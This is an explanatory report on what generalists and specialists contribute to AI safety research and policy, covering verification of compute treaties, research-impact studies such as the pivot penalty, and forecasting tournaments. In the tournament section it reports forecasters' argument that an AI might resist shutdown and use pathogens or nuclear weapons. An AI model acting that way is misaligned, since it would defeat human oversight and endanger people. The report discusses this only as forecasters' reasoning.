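# Generalists and specialists in AI research and policy: what breadth of knowledge contributes and where it falls short

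## What do "generalist" and "specialist" mean in AI research and policy?

A generalist has knowledge and experience in several fields, but less depth in each than a specialist, who focuses on one narrow field. Most people who work on AI safety and AI governance fall somewhere between the two.

AI safety is the work of making AI systems unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds systemic risks, which arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as its effect on jobs. Much technical safety research concerns alignment, a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. AI governance is about who makes decisions on AI, and how. Brundage (2024), who managed a policy team at OpenAI when he wrote his guide to AI policy careers, uses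 "governance" as a synonym for "policy", which he describes as authoritative decision-making about AI by public and private actors, in theory and in practice.

Bengio and colleagues cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable software, labour markets and human autonomy in a single volume, and nobody is an expert in all of these. A more basic difficulty is that a single decision can depend on several fields at once.

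### One treaty, several kinds of expert

Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation. (In training, a model learns from data, and the largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for months.) Could either country check that the other was complying?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. An inspector must confirm that the declared work on large clusters of chips was what the owner said it was, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

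The first job belongs largely to chip engineers and machine-learning researchers. Security features inside a chip could log what it did. Devices on the cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, or power meters could show whether a data centre drew about as much electricity as its declared work required. An inspector could also rerun part of a training run and check whether the result was the same. Each method has its own unsolved problems, which require different expertise. Hardware specialists have to establish that a finished chip matches its published design, and machine-learning specialists have to work out whether someone could cheat by crafting data and code that would pass a partial rerun.

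Finding hidden data centres is a job for intelligence analysts as much as for engineers. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which searched public records and satellite images for large sites only, located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less computing power, finding hidden chips will become intractable before the other parts of enforcement do. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles.

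Those frictions could defeat the treaty even if the engineering works. National law would have to require laboratories and cloud companies to keep records that nobody can alter undetected. Whistleblowers would need protection from their own governments. Someone would also have to decide how much doubt is tolerable, which no instrument can determine. Mark Daley describes a precedent in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay in the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the two numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty and did not come from seismologists. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that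 year did not cover underground tests.

Daley argues that the parts of the problem are interdependent, so that improving one can make another worse. The professions therefore cannot each solve their own part and hand over the result. More detailed records of chip use give an inspector more assurance, but they also show a rival how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. An engineer who improves the monitoring may therefore make the diplomat's task harder without knowing it. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries would accept needs more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

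### Mixed teams and broad people

Organisations in the field hire from many disciplines. Brundage's list of the backgrounds on his team at OpenAI includes political science, law, computer science, technology policy, economics, philosophy, and science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology develop). He had no single profile in mind when hiring, and he found no formal credential that assured him a candidate would add value. He gave a lot of weight to written work. The senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

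A team can cover many fields without including any generalists, for example if each of its seven members specialises deeply in a different field. Baker and colleagues worked partly in this way. The five of them read across machine learning, AI policy, computer security and cryptography, international relations and arms control, then asked 18 experts to point out errors in their findings or answer narrower technical questions. The treaty example therefore shows that the work needs knowledge from several fields, but it doesn't show how much of that breadth any one person needs.

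### What breadth costs

Spreading the same years of study over more fields leaves less depth in each. The economist Katharine Anderson built a small mathematical model of this trade-off in *Specialists and Generalists* (2011). She assumes that everyone can learn only so much and that entering a new field takes effort, because a newcomer has to learn its jargon and literature and get to know its people.

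Suppose there are two fields with three useful skills each, and that entering a field or learning a skill takes one unit of effort. A person with four units can be a specialist, who enters one field and learns all three of its skills, or a generalist, who enters both fields and learns two skills in total. If any one skill fails to solve a given problem with probability *p*, the specialist succeeds with probability 1 − *p*³ and the generalist with probability 1 − *p*², so the specialist always does better. If people may work on any problem they like, nobody has a reason to be a generalist.

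Breadth becomes an advantage when barriers keep people out of fields they have not studied, because a specialist then has no chance of solving problems from the other field. If a share *s* of all problems falls in the specialist's field, the specialist's chance of success drops to *s*(1 − *p*³), while the generalist's remains 1 − *p*². The generalist does better as long as neither field's share of the problems exceeds (1 − *p*²)/(1 − *p*³). This limit falls as problems get harder, so specializing is the better choice in more cases. The limit is about 97% when each skill fails 20% of the time and about 70% when each skill fails 90% of the time.

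Anderson also finds that individuals may specialise more than is good for the group. With ten people and the same hard problems, a group of generalists is more likely to produce at least one solution until the larger field's share reaches about 92%. When the share is between 70% and 92%, each person does best to specialise in the larger field, but the group does worse because nobody works on the smaller field's problems.

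The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that each skill works or fails by itself, so nobody can solve a problem by combining two skills. This excludes recombination, which means joining existing pieces of knowledge to make a new idea, and which many admirers of breadth value most. Anderson's extension to problems with several parts, each best suited to a different field's tools, is closer to the treaty case. In that version, breadth can be an advantage even without barriers, as long as having the best tool for each part makes a large difference.

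### The T-shaped profile and tacit knowledge

Many people compromise between breadth and depth by learning one field deeply and gaining a working knowledge of several others. Recruiters call this profile "T-shaped", with the vertical bar standing for the deep field and the horizontal bar for the others. Wikipedia's article *T-shaped skills* traces the phrase to internal use at the consultancy McKinsey in the 1980s and to a popular piece by David Guest in 1991. Tim Brown, who headed the design firm IDEO, later used the idea to choose people for mixed creative teams.

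Writers define the horizontal bar of the T slightly differently. Brown, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2015), called it "the disposition for collaboration across disciplines", which is an attitude. The Wikipedia article adds an ability to apply knowledge from outside one's own field. The difference matters because a lawyer can be eager to work with chip engineers and still be unable to understand them. In this report, a "T-shaped" person must also know something about the other fields.

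Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people learn it by practice or in the company of those who have it. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a cyclist who can ride perfectly well but cannot say how he keeps his balance. Because tacit knowledge is hard to learn quickly, entering a field takes more effort than the reading list suggests.

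AI work has plenty of it. Brundage dislikes the label "non-technical" and breaks "technicalness" into a messy cluster of skills, including mathematics, coding, jargon, knowledge of the research literature and a sense of who is working on what. He notes that some nominally technical people lack parts of this cluster. He puts the most weight on an intuitive grasp of what current systems can do, which comes from a lot of experimenting with them. A newcomer can learn the jargon from papers but not this intuition, which also goes out of date as the systems change.

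### Two meanings of "generalist"

In AI safety, "generalist" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Organisations often use the word to describe someone's job rather than the breadth of their knowledge. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, use it for programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff, founders, heads of organisations and "fieldbuilders", who bring new people into AI safety. They believe such people are in short supply.

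They also separate "hard" from "soft" operations. Hard operations means finance, law and human resources, where an experienced professional can usually do the job without knowing much about AI safety. They argue that in soft operations, such as programme and talent management, professional expertise matters less than general competence and a good understanding of the field.

Some people object to calling these jobs "generalist", as they see each one as a specialism in its own right. The objection is a good one, because someone who has spent fifteen years running research programmes has a deep and narrow skill, much of it tacit. Kairos and Constellation partly concede this with their category of "hard operations". Breadth of knowledge varies independently of job, since a programme manager may have it and so may a researcher with no management duties.

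From here on, "generalist" means a person with broad knowledge, and "generalist role" means a job outside research, such as programme management, operations or fieldbuilding. This report is mainly about generalists.

### Three claims for breadth

People who praise generalists tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that breadth yields ideas. Brundage says the most influential ideas often come from connections between distant disciplines, though he warns against becoming a "dilettante" and tells readers to have a niche. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), a study of scientific careers, offers some support for the claim, linking a larger share of generalists on a team to a higher chance of highly disruptive work.

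Another is that breadth improves judgment, so a person who can look at a question from several fields will forecast better or give sounder advice. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin supplied the usual image of a fox who knows many things and a hedgehog who knows one big thing. Anderson cites mixed evidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that generalists tended to forecast better than specialists, while a range of studies found that patients tended to do better under specialists than under general practitioners. Whether breadth helps probably depends a great deal on the kind of task.

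The last claim is that breadth lets specialists understand one another. In the treaty case, a person with this breadth would notice that a proposed chip log gives away a military secret and explain the problem to the engineer and the diplomat in terms each accepts. This person does not need to have original ideas or forecast well, and may not need to be able to design a chip. Sociologists use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to do its work.

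## Do generalists or specialists do better research?

Generalists seem to do better research in subjects that change slowly, and specialists in subjects that change fast. Researchers who move far from their earlier work tend to write papers that are cited less, although the field they join may still benefit from having them.

### How breadth could produce ideas

The argument for breadth in research is that someone who knows about a wider range of things can try more unusual combinations of ideas. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: physicists who turned to biology brought quantitative methods that helped launch molecular biology, and psychologists who entered economics changed how economists understand decisions.

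Suppose a specialist knows 100 ideas in one field and a generalist knows 50 in each of two fields. Each can form 4,950 different pairs of ideas, because *n* ideas form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. But 2,500 of the generalist's pairs join an idea from one field to an idea from the other, and a specialist in either field can form none of those. Breadth therefore gives the generalist the same number of combinations, but includes many that fewer other people can try.

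Now suppose that 40 new ideas appear in the first field. The specialist, who reads only that field, learns all 40. The generalist, who divides the same reading time between two fields, learns only 20. The specialist now knows 140 ideas and can form 9,730 pairs, a gain of 4,780, while the generalist knows 120 and can form 7,140, a gain of 2,190. The faster pace in the first field therefore gives the specialist more than twice as many new pairs as the generalist.

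This result depends on the second field not changing, because the generalist loses out by spending time on a field with few new ideas. If 40 new ideas appear in each field and the generalist learns 20 from each, the generalist also ends up with 140 ideas and 9,730 pairs. Rapid change in both fields does not favour specialists, at least on this arithmetic.

Counting pairs also treats them as equally good, when nearly all are worthless. The hard part is recognising a good one, and depth helps. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) cites two classic findings from psychology. Chess masters who look at a board very briefly can recall where every piece stood. Expert physicists sort problems by the physical principle involved, while novices sort them by features of the wording. A generalist may know 50 ideas in a field but understand them only as a novice does.

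### Fixed habits and the burden of knowledge

A drawback of specialists' depth is that it makes them rely on habit. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a given amount of water with three jugs. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, for instance, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jug, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems that could all be solved this way, Luchins set others that had both this laborious solution and a much simpler one. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3, the old method gives 20 units (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3.

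Teodoridis and colleagues recount that none of Luchins's participants who had worked through all five practice problems found the simpler solution. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, or fixation. The participants had practised for minutes rather than decades, but many later studies have replicated and extended the result. When Luchins warned another group to be careful after the same practice, more than 60% of them found the simpler solution. A colleague who asks whether there is an easier way may therefore help a specialist as much as knowing a second field would.

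*Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to real invention. Franke and colleagues asked carpenters, roofers and inline skaters to improve safety equipment for their own activity and for others. Each group's solutions were more novel for the other activities than for its own. This supports the idea that distance from a field's routines frees people to think differently, though more novel solutions are not necessarily better.

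But researchers also face what the economist Benjamin Jones called the "burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, or by narrowing their field and relying on colleagues for the rest. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) reports that one major index of journals was already gaining more than 1.4 million articles a year across 251 fields. In the made-up example, knowing 50 ideas in each field may no longer be enough to reach the edge of either. The generalist can still form 2,500 pairs across the two, but may not be able to tell which of them specialists have already tried or know to be hopeless.

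*Beginner's Charm* (2025) suggests that the burden is not all that matters. It reports that teams with a larger share of first-time authors tended to write more disruptive papers, meaning roughly that later authors cite the paper without also citing the work it built on. The pattern holds across disciplines, periods and team sizes, but it is only a correlation, and teams full of first-time authors may choose different kinds of project. First-time authors are also usually not outsiders, since most doctoral students publish first in the field that trained them, so the finding is stronger evidence for the value of a fresh perspective than for the value of breadth.

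### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

It is hard to test whether a field's pace favours generalists or specialists, because successful researchers speed up their own fields. Teodoridis and colleagues found a case in which the pace changed for reasons unrelated to the researchers they studied.

The Soviet Union had some of the world's best mathematicians, but it stopped them from publishing abroad or working with foreigners and tightly controlled their travel. When these restrictions fell away after 1989, many unfamiliar results reached the rest of the world at once. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned from a mathematician named Reshetikhin that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The Soviet lead was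 much greater in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than in others, so the frontier of knowledge advanced much further in those subfields than elsewhere in mathematics.

The authors used a database in which editors give every mathematics paper a main subject code, with 33 codes for theoretical mathematics. They excluded Soviet mathematicians, along with any paper that had a Soviet co-author, and kept people who had published at least four papers between 1980 and 1989. They gave each person a breadth score of

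1 − √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₃₃²),

where each *s* is the share of that person's papers in one subfield. Someone who published in a single subfield scores 0, and someone who split their papers evenly between two scores 0.29. Specialists were those who scored exactly 0. Generalists were the top tenth, who scored above 0.290, a cut-off that an even split between two subfields (0.293) just passes. The authors dropped everyone in between, which left 6,358 mathematicians.

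The generalists had been more productive than the specialists before 1989, partly because people who write more papers have more chances to publish in a second subfield. A second version of the analysis accounted for this by matching each of 2,038 specialists to a generalist with a similar publication record. Its results were slightly stronger.

They then compared how each group's output changed after the collapse, allowing for each person's earlier record. The table gives results for the full sample. "Faster" areas are those where Soviet work had been most important. The second row combines two of the paper's estimates.

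| Change in yearly output after 1989 | Number of papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slower areas | −8% | −22% |
| Specialists relative to generalists, faster areas | about +26% | about +43% |
| Generalists in faster areas relative to generalists in slower ones | −23% | −37% |
| Specialists in faster areas relative to specialists in slower ones | +5% (not statistically significant) | +16% |

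The paper also gives a larger figure, 83%, for how much better specialists did relative to generalists in faster areas than in slower ones. INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, a summary by one of the authors, presents the 83% as the specialists' lead in papers published, which overstates the effect.

Collaboration changed in the same direction. In slower areas, specialists' number of collaborators fell by 7% relative to generalists'. In faster areas, again with slower areas as the baseline, it rose by up to 46% relative to generalists'. Specialists in the faster areas also worked more with one another and less with generalists. Some of the generalists' decline may therefore reflect a loss of partners and attention more than a loss of good ideas. The data cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters to employers because they can give a generalist specialist colleagues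 more easily than a specialist's grasp of the frontier.

The result is more convincing than most in this literature. The groups had not begun to diverge before 1989. The pattern also appears in Japan, which has no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition from emigrants does not explain it.

How far this finding applies outside mathematics is less certain, because even the generalists in the study were all theoretical mathematicians. Algebra and geometry are much closer to each other than machine learning and treaty law are, and the drawbacks and benefits of breadth could both be larger when the fields are further apart. The paper also warns that the study covered only one kind of change, in which new Soviet results added to what mathematicians knew without overturning it. When a scientific revolution overturns the foundations of a field, specialists may lose their advantage,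 because their habits and methods depend on the old foundations.

### The pivot penalty

The mathematicians were already generalists or specialists when the shock came. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues including Benjamin Jones, examines what happens when researchers change subject. Published in *Nature* in 2025, it analyses 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2020.

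They measured each pivot by comparing the journals a paper cites with the journals the researcher had cited in earlier work, as Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* explains. The less similar the two sets are, the larger the pivot. A physicist who has always cited physics journals and now writes a paper that cites mostly economics journals has made a large pivot, even if the mathematics is the same as before. For patents, which seldom cite journals in the same way, the team used the codes that classify inventions by technology.

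A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Patents showed a similar decline.

The penalty for changing subject shrank but did not disappear when the team compared papers by the same person. A researcher's low-pivot work was 2.1% more likely to be high-impact, and their high-pivot work 1.8% less likely. Weaker researchers may change subject more often, perhaps because their old work was going badly, but this does not fully explain the penalty. Career stage, productivity and collaboration did not explain it either, and it appeared in almost every field.

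The Covid-19 pandemic provided another test, because it gave researchers in many fields a reason to change subject that had little to do with how their careers were going. The team compared 83,000 papers on Covid-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020. The Covid papers had more impact than average, because interest in the disease was worldwide. But the further researchers had moved from their earlier work to write these papers, the less impact the papers had. Working on a popular subject seems to increase everyone's impact, but newcomers still have less than researchers who were already in the field.

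If weak researchers are not the explanation, it may be what people lose when they move. According to Xiang and colleagues, Hill and colleagues found support for three such losses: expertise, reputation and professional contacts. It matters which of these dominates, because a lack of expertise would make pivoters' work worse, while a lack of reputation or contacts may only mean that fewer people read it.

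Xiang and colleagues partly separated these by looking at people with little reputation to lose. They studied all 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. They used the text of about ten million published abstracts to measure how far apart the two subjects were, then compared applicants to the same programme in the same year who had similar grades, test scores and backgrounds.

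An average-sized pivot was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against a baseline of 15%. This is a small difference, about the same as that associated with a 0.06-point lower undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale. Among people who enrolled, the average pivoter was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time. Pivoters published about as many papers as other students and received about as many citations. They were also no more likely to have an exceptional early record, which counts against the idea that pivoting is a risk that brings a few people great success.

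The penalty therefore begins before anyone has a scientific reputation. Prejudice alone doesn't seem to explain it. If admissions committees were rejecting good applicants because they came from the wrong subject, the pivoters who got in should have done better than their classmates, and they did not. This is a rough test, since Xiang and colleagues followed only early publications at one university. Contacts may also matter even at this stage. A recommendation from someone in the target field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty, although this could have been chance when using the study's main measure of distance.

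### What citations leave out

C. Brandon Ogbunu, a Yale biologist who has also published on the US prison population, argues in Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* that the result supports a cynical view of science, in which recognition depends on networks and pedigree rather than quality. He says scientists may ignore a good paper because they do not know the author's name, but he grants that some suspicion of outsiders is justified, because a cell biologist who wants to study linguistics must first learn the field's history and methods. When *Nature* published the study, its editors wrote that willingness to explore new fields deserves encouragement, according to Academica's summary of the editorial, *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

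Ogbunu is right that citations reflect a paper's audience as well as its quality. A physicist who has spent 20 years among physicists has regular readers, few of whom will read the same person's work in economics. The result for patents makes it less likely that academic citation habits explain the whole penalty, but it does not rule out a loss of audience, since inventors have networks too. A lack of readers does not explain why the graduates in Xiang and colleagues' study were slower, however. The penalty probably comes partly from a lack of training and partly from a lack of recognition, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

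The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an open review of an earlier version of the paper, praises its data but raises other doubts: the timing of rewards, changing preferences among journals, and the use of journals where fields might have served better. If readers take longer to discover work by an unfamiliar author, an early count of citations will understate its influence. And if a whole field takes up a new journal, its members may appear to pivot when they have only followed their colleagues. Dashun Wang, who co-wrote the study, told Physics World that changing direction carries a penalty "at least initially", which leaves open how long the penalty lasts.

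The same evaluator thought the study under-explored the benefits of pivoting, and this seems to be its most serious gap. The study measures how the pivoter's own papers fare, but not what the receiving field gains. Suppose a physicist writes an obscure paper that shows biologists how to use a method, and a biologist then uses it in a famous one. Most of the citations go to the biologist, and the physicist's pivot looks like a failure. Ogbunu gives the example of Erwin Schrödinger, the physicist whose book *What Is Life?* (1944) became a landmark in biology. But Schrödinger was already famous, so, as Ogbunu admits, we can learn little about the average pivoter from him.

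Private and common interests also differ in Anderson's model of specialists and generalists, where people may specialise more than is good for the group. In science, it may be sensible for most researchers to stay in their field, yet better for science as a whole if more of them moved. The pivot penalty is good evidence about what benefits individual researchers, but almost no evidence about what benefits science as a whole.

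### Unusual combinations in familiar work

A researcher can also borrow from another field without moving there. Uzzi and colleagues studied how much unfamiliar material the most influential papers contain. For every pair of works in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, they noted which two journals the works came from. They then shuffled the citations between papers at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received. A pair of journals was conventional if researchers cited the two together more often than in the shuffled version, and unusual if less often. In 1980, for example, researchers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, and together with *Life Sciences* far less often.

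Each paper received two scores. The score of its median pair shows how conventional most of its sources are. The 

score from the most unusual tenth of its pairs shows whether the paper brings in anything strange. The table gives the percentage of papers of each type that became "hits", which were among the 5% most cited eight years after publication.

| Bulk of the references | With some unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
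|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the typical paper | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional than the typical paper | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The papers with the most impact were mostly very conventional but contained something unexpected. Impact peaked when the bulk of a paper was more conventional than 85% to 95% of others. Some novelty helped at every level of conventionality, but a paper that combined unfamiliar things throughout had no more impact than the average paper.

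This is compatible with the pivot penalty because the two studies measure different things. Uzzi and colleagues compare a paper's sources with what scientists in general usually combine, while Hill and colleagues compare them with what the same author used before. A chemist who moves into economics and cites only economics journals has made a huge pivot but may have combined nothing unusual. An economist who stays in economics and borrows one technique from chemistry has made a rare combination with only a small pivot, and on this evidence has better prospects than the chemist. Consistent with this, Wang suggests that people who do want to move anchor their new work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one.

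These results don't show that generalists write the successful papers, because Uzzi and colleagues recorded reference lists, not what the authors knew. The mixture may come from teams instead. Unusual pairs appeared in 36.1% of papers by one author, 39.8% of papers by two, and 49.7% of papers by three or more, and the larger teams' papers were no less conventional. A team of specialists from different fields could produce this pattern, though someone on it would still have to notice that one member's technique would solve another's problem.

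### Insiders and newcomers in AI

AI research moves fast, which by the Soviet evidence should favour specialists. It also draws people in. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and sorted the researchers who wrote them each year into AI, computer systems or theory. It found 918,862 switches between these areas, of which 53.8% ended in AI. Each switch counts separately, so a researcher who alternates between AI and systems adds to the total every time, and half of those moves end in AI. The finding that AI gained more people than it lost in every year of the period is therefore better evidence of migration than the 53.8% share.

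The influx seems to have made people with deep expertise in a part of AI harder to find, just as more work needs their attention. In 73,089 peer reviews, mostly for AI conferences, reviewers' average confidence in their assessments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that many newcomers have become reviewers, and that reviewers increasingly receive papers whose AI methods lie outside their expertise.

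But the field is also young, so the burden of knowledge should be lighter. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks that people can get into deep learning quickly. Some of what has happened in AI also looks like the kind of revolution that Teodoridis and colleagues set aside. Lu and colleagues point out that most researchers dismissed neural networks for decades, though they now dominate the field. When the majority turned out to be wrong, its experience with other methods became much less useful, and newcomers had less to catch up on. Large language models may have made older specialisms in language processing less useful too, though nobody has tested that with the care of the Soviet study.

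*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes a steady supply of researchers entering AI from statistical physics, molecular biology, electrical engineering and signal processing. Established scientists in general have also become more willing to move to new areas. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) puts their average pivot at 0.256 in 2025, up from 0.223 in 2022.

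But many of these people do not set out to do research on AI itself. Xu and colleagues followed 7,106 researchers who had published on language models and divided them into insiders, who help to build the models, and outsiders, who apply them in fields such as medicine or psychology. After outsiders took up language models, their work became more applied and crossed disciplines more often, while insiders began to collaborate across a wider range of institutions. A psychologist who uses a language model to study human reasoning is combining ideas in a new way, but within psychology, where they already know enough to judge the result. They seem closer to the economist who borrows a technique than to the chemist who changes profession.

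None of these studies compares the quality of AI research by people from other disciplines with that of people trained in AI. Until a study does, it is reasonable to assume that specialists' advantage in fast-moving fields extends to the parts of AI safety closest to the models, such as new training methods, where people fall behind if they are away for a few months.

Other parts depend on knowledge that changes slowly, such as the principles of treaty verification or contract law. Someone who learned these well a decade ago can spend most of their reading time on AI. In the made-up example, that person would not be limited to 20 of the 40 new ideas and would still have the second field to combine them with. Maintaining this kind of breadth probably takes much less time than trying to keep up with two fast-moving fields.

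Such combinations also appear to be rare, even between closely related fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as social bias. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between them. A few people therefore account for most of the links, and much of the connection between the fields would be lost if they moved on to other work.

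## Do generalists or specialists forecast AI better?

AI specialists have so far forecast AI progress somewhat better than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, usually without special training in them. But both groups expected much less progress than there has been. The two groups have done about equally well across a wider range of questions, and it is too early to tell which is right about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century.

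### Foxes, hedgehogs and superforecasters

Much of the case for breadth in forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean. He spent years collecting experts' forecasts and published the results in 2005. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters?* reports that most experts did little better than chance, and no better than "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for experts forecasting outside their own speciality.

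Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms to divide experts into foxes and hedgehogs. The foxes were more willing to change their minds, and they forecast better than the hedgehogs, who might explain every crisis by a single idea, such as the balance of military power.

This is weaker evidence for generalists than it sounds, because the foxes were experts too. They were foxes because of how they reasoned, so a specialist in Soviet politics who weighs economics, history and the leaders' personalities can be a fox without knowing a second field well.

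Superforecasters came later, from a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". They stayed accurate in later years, which suggests they had skill as well as luck. A claim then spread that they had beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30%.

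Gavin Leech (writing as "technicalities") and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, found surprisingly little evidence. The 30% figure comes from comparing two different ways of combining forecasts. The analysts used a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. The volunteers' forecasts were combined by a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. Pushing the result makes sense when people hold different evidence. If five people each have a separate reason to think an event is 70% likely, the five reasons together justify a forecast above 70%.

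When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. The formula also drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers along with a few dozen superforecasters, so its results reveal little about superforecasters in particular. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, concedes in its reply, *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

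The analysts may not have been forecasting within their specialties. A reader of the review pointed out that they chose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble.

The other studies show small differences. In the one that Leech and Yagudin thought best, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers suspected that expertise might help more in machine learning than in most subjects, since predicting what larger models will be able to do requires some understanding of how they work. They suggested looking to machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting, but with only 40% confidence.

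### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute began a more direct comparison in June 2022. Through October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The experts specialised in one of these subjects or in existential risk generally, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

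Participants in the four-stage tournament first forecast alone and then worked in teams, and superforecasters and experts debated only in the later stages. The organisers offered prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. They could not wait for the answers to questions about years after 2030, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts, and those who came closest scored best.

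Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| AI causes… | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
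| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts were also more pessimistic about other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

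The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When Hadshar and colleagues asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A policymaker asking only whether AI risk deserved more money would have gotten the same answer from either group.

Doubts that powerful AI would arrive were not the main reason for the gap either. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters' estimate.

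In the teams' written arguments, sceptics also said that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They expected people to defend themselves and governments to regulate AI. Those who were more worried replied that an AI might have reason to stop people from shutting it down, that it could use engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons, and that it might need to succeed only once.

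### Why nobody changed their mind

After four months, neither side had changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. They find it easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when their forecasts can't be checked for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

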